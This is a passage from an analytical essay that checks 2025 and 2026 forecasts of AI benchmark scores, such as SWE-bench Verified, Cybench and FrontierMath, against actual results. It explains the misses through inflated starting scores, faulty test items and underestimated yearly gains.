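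The scores shown to respondents may largely explain two of the survey's errors. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the organizers added its reported 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified to the survey. That score was the best of five attempts (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*), but the survey's rules allowed only one. The best score that met the rules was about 62%. The median forecast of 88% was 1.06 logits above 71.7%. The same growth from 62% would give 83%, only 2 points above the actual result.

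Forecasters started from a Cybench score that was too low. The survey materials gave the best score as 35% because the organizers did not know that a US government institute had measured 45% for o1. If forecasters had added the same growth in log-odds to 45%, their median would have been 71% instead of 62%, closing almost half of the gap to the actual result. Some respondents also expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny.

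The same questions were also on Metaculus, where at most 12 people answered each one. Their forecasts were closer on Cybench (70.3%) and OSWorld (70.8%) but overestimated SWE-bench Verified slightly more (89.3%).

The nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath combined two groups of forecasts with large errors in opposite directions. The median forecast made before o3 was about 30 points too low, and the median made after OpenAI reported about 25% for o3 was about 10 points too high. Together, the two groups happened to give 40%. OpenAI measured the starting score, but Epoch AI measured the result, and Epoch AI's own highest score for o3 was 18.7%. Forecasters who saw OpenAI's figure therefore started several points too high by Epoch AI's measure.

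### Other forecasts for 2025 and 2026

*AI in 2030*, Epoch AI's September 2025 report, extended curves to estimate when models would solve several benchmarks. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, included dated predictions, which the project checked in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Todd reviewed his own forecasts and those of several other groups in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The table adds an older contest for comparison.

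| Forecast | Method | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest, MATH, June 2022 | judgment | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Steinhardt's contest, MMLU, June 2022 | judgment | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| *AI 2027*, SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | judgment | 85% | 74.5% |
| *AI in 2030*, SWE-bench | curve | solved in 2026 | depends on the ceiling |
| *AI in 2030*, RE-Bench | curve | solved in 2027 | 75% of the way by the end of 2025 |
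| *AI in 2030*, FrontierMath | curve | solved in 2027 at the earliest | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, FrontierMath, end of 2026 | judgment | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Expert panel, LiveCodeBench Pro, 2026 | judgment | 14% | 33% or 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI researchers, a famous unsolved mathematics problem | judgment | about 2054 | apparently September 2026 |

Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, organized a 2021 contest in which experienced forecasters predicted AI scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on MMLU. Google's Minerva then scored almost four times the forecast on MATH by taking the most common answer from many attempts. With a single attempt per problem, it scored 33.6%, still more than twice the forecast. An analysis for Open Philanthropy also found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had underestimated progress on benchmarks.

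*AI 2027* erred in the other direction. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions had reached about 65% of the expected pace. That estimate weights categories of predictions equally, and a plain average over predictions gives 75%. The scenario's starting score on SWE-bench Verified was 72%, which again appears to be o3's best-of-five result. Its forecast for coding time horizons is harder to judge because the published chart contained an error. The actual trend ran at 66% of the pace shown in the chart, but at 104% of the pace in a central trajectory of the underlying model.

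Whether a forecast came true can also depend on the rules for counting results. The blog post *Checking in on AI-2027* first concluded that the scenario's predictions for August 2025 had come true a few weeks late. The post compared the OSWorld forecast with scores on a revised version of the test. Its author then found an agent that had beaten the forecast by choosing among ten attempts.

Epoch AI counted a RE-Bench score of 1.5 as 100%, so 1.13 is about 75%, with all of 2027 still to come. The FrontierMath forecast was too slow, since models nearly solved the benchmark before the earliest date it gave. But in September 2025 about 43% of the problems in the three main tiers had errors, so no model was likely to score much above 57%, and the forecast could come true only because Epoch AI repaired the test.

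Faulty tasks also make it hard to say when models have solved SWE-bench Verified. At the end of 2025, their scores were close to the 83.6% ceiling that OpenAI's audit implies, but still far from 100%.

The AI Digest and its partners ran another survey for 2026. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the survey closed on 25 January, and its forecasts cover the whole year, so final results are not due yet.

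### Todd's review and its sources

Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, were furthest off, along with the general public. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected faster progress than most people did, but two of his five formal forecasts missed, both because they predicted much slower progress than occurred.

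His sources mostly support the conclusion, though some details differ. He gives the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2025 as 53%, while the Forecasting Research Institute reported 33% on the hard problems. The problem set is so small that this gap may amount to only three problems, and both scores are far above the experts' median.

Todd also writes that most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and that models got there in April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) supports the claim about forecasters. Its panel, which answered between 20 April and 11 May, expected a horizon of three to four hours in December. If Todd's date is right, models had already reached the low end of that range at about the time the panel made its forecast.

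In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a mathematics problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had put the chance of this happening by December 2027 at 7%.

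The conclusion fits forecasts for 2026 much better than forecasts for 2025. The AI Digest respondents were too high on one benchmark, too low on two and close on two. Cotra, who came third among them, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores. *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred. Todd cites a newer estimate that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, up from about 65% at the start of 2026. One would expect this pattern if progress sped up during the period.

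### Why forecasts from flattering scores came out too low

Luck, generous test settings and leaked answers all tend to raise published scores. Forecasts based on those scores should therefore be too high, yet many were too low. An equation in log-odds helps to separate the causes:

$$\text{result} - \text{forecast} = (b_{\text{result}} - b_{\text{input}}) + T\,(a - \hat a)$$

Here *b* is the amount by which published scores exceed fair ones, both in the data behind the forecast and in the result. *T* is the number of years between the data and the result, *a* is the true yearly gain, and *â* is the yearly gain the forecaster expected.

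If developers report both the input scores and the later results, and inflate them equally, the two *b* terms cancel, so inflated inputs need not make a forecast too high. Inflation can explain a forecast that is too low only if the results are more inflated than the inputs. When only the input was inflated, as with o3's scores on FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, the forecasts came out too high.

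Pimpale and colleagues' forecast of 87% on SWE-bench Verified may have a related flaw. The forecast was based on both results from a simple scaffold and strong results from public scaffolds. If more of the strong results came from newer models, combining the two made the curve too steep, so *â* was too large.

Underestimating the yearly gain can easily matter more than such effects. Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 afterwards. Todd says that in early 2025 he did not know which trend would continue, so his forecasts were often halfway between the two, at about 11.9 points a year. If the faster trend continued, such a forecast would be 3.6 index points too low after one year. On a test as steep as ARC-AGI, the result would then be 68% when the forecast was 50%. On WeirdML, where scores rise more gradually, it would be 57%. By comparison,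 developers' reported scores on GPQA Diamond averaged only 1.1 points above Epoch AI's own.

Todd also blames his error on not fully appreciating that, on an S-curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. The two steps are similar in log-odds (0.71 and 0.81), whereas a rise from 10% to 12% is only 0.20. A forecaster who extrapolates in percentage points will underestimate later gains on a benchmark whose scores have just begun to rise.

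Excessive caution cannot be the whole explanation, because extrapolating a curve does not involve discounting the trend, and the curves missed too. The Cybench curve missed by almost as much as the survey did, and the RE-Bench curve by far more. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that reasoning models might make their forecasts too low, which is consistent with both misses. It does not explain SWE-bench Verified, where the high-elicitation forecast was too high, although faulty tasks may have hidden some of the progress there.

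More computing power at test time probably contributed too. Epoch AI raised its token limit for FrontierMath tenfold in November 2025, weeks before the survey's deadline, so the newest models could work for longer than the models forecasters had used as a baseline. This effect is hard to separate from the effect of reasoning models, because training a model to reason allows it to make good use of a larger token budget.

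A further change in pace is the most likely cause of the error for 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Extending the 2024 and 2025 trend without any discount would still have underestimated those models. The evidence does not show how much of the error each cause explains, but it suggests that *â* was too small by more than the inputs were too high.

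### A correct score can hide a wrong estimate of ability

The survey median for FrontierMath was less than a point away from the actual score of 40.7%, but anyone who took it as a forecast of mathematical ability badly underestimated the best model. If 43% of the problems were faulty and earned models no points, the model solved about 71% of the sound ones, and almost three quarters of its failures were on problems it could not have answered correctly.

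The same correction makes a forecast that seemed to have failed look fairly accurate. Epoch AI's reviewer had argued that 75% was a reasonable forecast because about a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, but concluded that this was wrong when the score came out at 40.7%. On the sound problems, the score was about 71%, only 4 points below the forecast. Some of those correct answers may have come from informal guesses instead of full solutions, so even 71% is not a clean measure of ability.

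SWE-bench Verified may be a similar case. Epoch AI doubted that faulty tasks had kept scores near 80%, because earlier estimates put the error rate at 5% to 10% and 87% of the tasks had been solved by at least one model. OpenAI's later audit found more faults than those estimates suggested, so forecasters who predicted 88% may have been roughly right about the models' programming ability but wrong about how faulty the test was.

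The best model outscored the human experts on RE-Bench, as forecast. That did not mean AI could do the experts' jobs. Epoch AI notes that the benchmark's tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many things happening at once. The AI Futures Project found that AI was speeding up AI research less than *AI 2027* had predicted for that point.

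The respondents' forecasts were also less accurate for effects outside the tests. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

Accurate forecasts of scores do little to settle disagreements about what the scores mean. Respondents who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 predicted the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. Someone can expect rapid gains on every test and still believe that general machine intelligence is decades away, because the tests leave out the hardest parts of human work.

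### What a dated forecast should state

Costa lists six things that a dated forecast should report. The table applies them to Pimpale and colleagues' forecast of 87% on SWE-bench Verified.

| Costa's item | What the forecast provides | What is missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The exact target | The best public score in January 2026 | Whether a score counts if it appears only in a developer's announcement |
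| The benchmark, its version and the state of its questions | SWE-bench Verified, with an assumed ceiling of 100% | How many tasks are faulty |
| The model, scaffold, tools, judge and computing budget | The benchmark's own tests as judge | One scaffold and budget, since nearly every public entry used its own |
| The models with all the necessary data, and the reasons for gaps | Arena ratings for 14 of the 17 models tested | Any allowance for why the others lack a rating |
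| The sources, their shared errors and independent repeats | The researchers' own runs, public leaderboards and Arena ratings | An allowance for errors that all Arena ratings share |
| A backtest with rules fixed in advance | Errors on six older benchmarks | A test on agent benchmarks, or over a full year |

The list lets readers see which assumptions a date or score depends on, so they can revise the forecast when one fails. Costa does not ask forecasters to fill every gap before making a forecast.

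Changing the assumed ceiling changes the forecast. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best public score was 62.2%, and the original forecast of 87% is 1.40 logits higher. With a ceiling of 83.6%, the starting score becomes 74.4% of what is achievable. Adding the same 1.40 logits gives 92.2% of the achievable score, or 77% on the published scale. Refitting the curve would give a somewhat different number, but the actual result of 80.9% lies between the two forecasts. In March 2025, nobody knew how many tasks were faulty. Because Pimpale and colleagues had stated their ceiling, readers could make this correction as soon as OpenAI published its audit.
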